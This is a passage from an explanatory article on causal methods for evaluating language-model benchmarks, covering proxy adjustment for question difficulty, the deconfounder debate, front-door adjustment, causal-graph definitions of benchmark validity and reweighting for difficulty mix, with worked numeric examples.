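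effect = [Cov(T, Y) × Cov(V, W) − Cov(T, V) × Cov(W, Y)] / [Var(T) × Cov(V, W) − Cov(T, V) × Cov(T, W)]

The formula uses the agreement between the labels to work out how reliable they are. Suppose both labels in the example are wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other. Then Cov(V, W) is 0.09, Cov(T, Y) is 0.09, the covariance of either label with T is −0.09, and its covariance with Y is −0.078. The variance of T is 0.25. The estimate is

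(0.0081 − 0.00702) / (0.0225 − 0.0081) = 0.00108 / 0.0144 = 0.075

This is the true effect of 7.5 points, even though the analyst knew neither the difficulty of any question nor the error rate of either label. The formula assumes a constant effect, but the example is symmetrical, so the effects of 5 and 10 points average out correctly. Miao and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear relationships. Their method still requires the proxies to carry enough information, with at least as many distinct values as there are levels of difficulty.

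This estimate is less precise than it would be if the analyst could observe true difficulty. With 1,000 questions, its standard error is about 5.7 points, so an effect of 7.5 points would not be statistically significant. With true difficulty observed, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

The more serious risk is that the two labels make the same mistakes. If one label is a copy of the other, the formula gives 28.5 points, exactly the result of adjusting for a single label. Ratings by two language models would be a poor choice, because models agree so much with one another when they disagree with students' results. A human grade and a failure rate from untreated models are more likely to err independently, but they will share an error if, for example, humans grade geometry too harshly and the untreated models are unusually bad at it. The treatment and the two labels must also be related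 only through difficulty, apart from any effect the treatment has on the outcome.

*A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) notes that applied researchers still rarely use proxy-based methods. These methods would suit benchmarks fairly well, since researchers can often collect another difficulty label later by running more models on the same questions.

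### Inferring difficulty from many treatments

Wang and Blei proposed in 2019 that researchers would not need proxies if they studied many treatments at once. Suppose an analyst records which of 20 concepts a model used on each question. If hard questions make the model use more concepts, the pattern of concepts contains information about difficulty. Their method fits a factor model, which explains the correlations among the treatments by a hidden variable, and then adjusts for the estimated value of that variable. The method can't detect a confounder that affects only one of the treatments, so Wang and Blei assume there is none.

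D'Amour published two counterexamples the same year. The first assumes that all relationships are linear and that the factor model has correctly determined how difficulty influences each of the 20 treatments. The records then provide 20 covariances, one between each treatment and the outcome. But there are 21 unknowns: the effects of the 20 treatments and the effect of difficulty on the outcome. Many combinations of effects therefore fit the records equally well, and a larger sample can't show which one is correct.

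In the second counterexample, there are so many treatments that their pattern reveals difficulty exactly. Difficulty is then no longer an unknown confounder, but positivity fails because some sets of concepts appear only on easy questions and others only on hard ones. D'Amour recommends using proxies or sensitivity analysis instead. A proxy that the treatments don't affect provides the equation missing from the first counterexample.

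Item response theory also fits a hidden variable, but from many models' answers rather than from the treatments. If the models answered without treatment, its difficulty estimate is a proxy like any other.

### Following the effect through an intermediate step

Front-door adjustment avoids measuring difficulty by measuring how the treatment works. Suppose a hint can help only by getting the model to write down a certain formula, M. The analyst estimates how much the hint increases the chance that the formula appears, and how much the formula then increases accuracy among answers that had the same treatment. The adjustment combines the two:

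P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_m P(m | t) Σ_t′ P(Y | m, t′) P(t′)

For example, suppose again that 400 easy and 100 hard questions get the hint and the others don't. The formula appears in 80% of hinted answers and 20% of the rest, regardless of difficulty, and using it raises accuracy by 10 points. The true effect of the hint is then 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The raw gap could be 33 points, but the front-door calculation gives 6 without using difficulty.

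The calculation works only if difficulty doesn't influence whether the formula appears, except through the hint. Suppose that with the hint, the formula appears in 90% of answers to easy questions and 40% of answers to hard ones, and that without the hint, it appears in 30% and 10% respectively. The true effect is now 4.5 points, but the calculation gives 18. Models are generally less likely to write a correct intermediate step for a hard question, so this assumption will rarely hold when difficulty is the confounder.

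Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, apply a version of the method with written reasoning as the intermediate step. They want to remove the influence of a model's internal biases on its answers, and they assume that those biases don't affect the reasoning directly. That is a strong assumption, since the same model writes the reasoning and the answers. They also hold the question fixed, which removes the sum over treatments from the formula and leaves a weighted average over different chains of reasoning and altered versions of the background text. They report that this improves accuracy, but a better way of choosing answers can improve accuracy even if the causal assumptions are false.

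### From a score to an ability

Suppose an analyst has solved all these problems and knows that a larger model really does cause higher scores on a benchmark. It is a further step to say that the larger model has more of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Truong and Koyejo represent this step with a causal graph of evaluation:

- training data → ability
- architecture → ability
- ability → score
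- benchmark design → properties of the questions → score
- prompt format → score

They also add arrows for things that can go wrong. One runs directly from contaminated training data to the score. Another runs from architecture to the score, if some architectures have an advantage on certain questions that is unrelated to the ability. They summarize their view as "Validity = no unblocked backdoor paths", meaning that a benchmark is valid if and only if the intended ability lies on every systematic path to the score.

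The heading and the fuller explanation state different conditions. Contamination creates a back-door path between ability and score because training data influences both (ability ← training data → score). An architectural advantage also creates one. Prompt format doesn't, because it affects the score but is connected to ability in this graph only through the score. A benchmark could therefore have no open back-door paths while an awkward prompt format lowered every score by 20 points, and only the fuller explanation would count this as a threat to validity.

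Closing the back-door paths is also not enough to make a benchmark valid. If every model scores 100%, there may be no back-door paths, but we can't learn anything about differences in ability from the scores. We also can't tell from the graph whether its "ability" is the one named in the benchmark's title, because an uncontaminated test of arithmetic has the same graph as an uncontaminated test of reasoning. Truong and Koyejo start from a definition by Borsboom, who considers a test valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. This definition requires a path from ability to score, which the back-door condition doesn't. It also allows other paths, so a test could meet it and still have some contamination.

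The absence of back-door paths is best understood as a condition for estimating how strongly ability affects scores. Even if that condition holds, ability is as hard to observe as difficulty. One standard check takes models with the same total score, compares groups of them on each question, and flags questions on which one group does unexpectedly well. Truong and Koyejo describe the total score here as a proxy for ability. If one model family memorized ten questions out of 1,000, the check will flag those ten. But if its memorization is spread evenly across the test, its total score will rise along with its score on each question, and no single question will look unusual.

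### How the mix of difficulties changes the result

As the 1,000-question example showed, the size of an average effect depends on a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions. The mix can also determine whether the average effect is positive or negative. Suppose longer reasoning raises accuracy by 10 points on hard questions and lowers it by 5 points on easy ones. It would then lower the overall score by 2 points on a benchmark where 20% of the questions are hard and raise it by 4 points on one where 60% are hard. Reporting the effect for each level of difficulty would let readers calculate the average for their own mix of questions.

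Sun, Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to the gap between two models. They prove a limit on how far the gap can move when the mix changes:

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the intended mix| ≤ L × W

W is the average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale, which runs from 0 to 1, to turn one mix into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. For MATH-500, W is 0.164 if the intended mix is spread evenly over the scale. If L is at most 20 points per unit of difficulty, the gap on MATH-500 is within 20 × 0.164 = 3.3 points of the gap on an even mix. A model that leads by 5 points on MATH-500 would then still lead on the even mix, but a model that leads by 2 points might not.

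Sun, Yu and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks and found that 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty. They propose the even spread as a neutral default when nobody has specified an intended mix. But they set the scale separately for each benchmark, so an even spread on an easy benchmark covers different difficulties from an even spread on a hard one. Stretching one part of the scale would also change which mix counts as even. A sample of the questions people will actually ask is a better target, if one is available.

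Reweighting can't help at difficulties where a benchmark has no questions. AMC 2023 has 40 questions, and the largest gap between neighboring difficulties covers 22% of the scale. A model could improve a lot on questions in that range without its score changing, however many times the researchers ran the benchmark.
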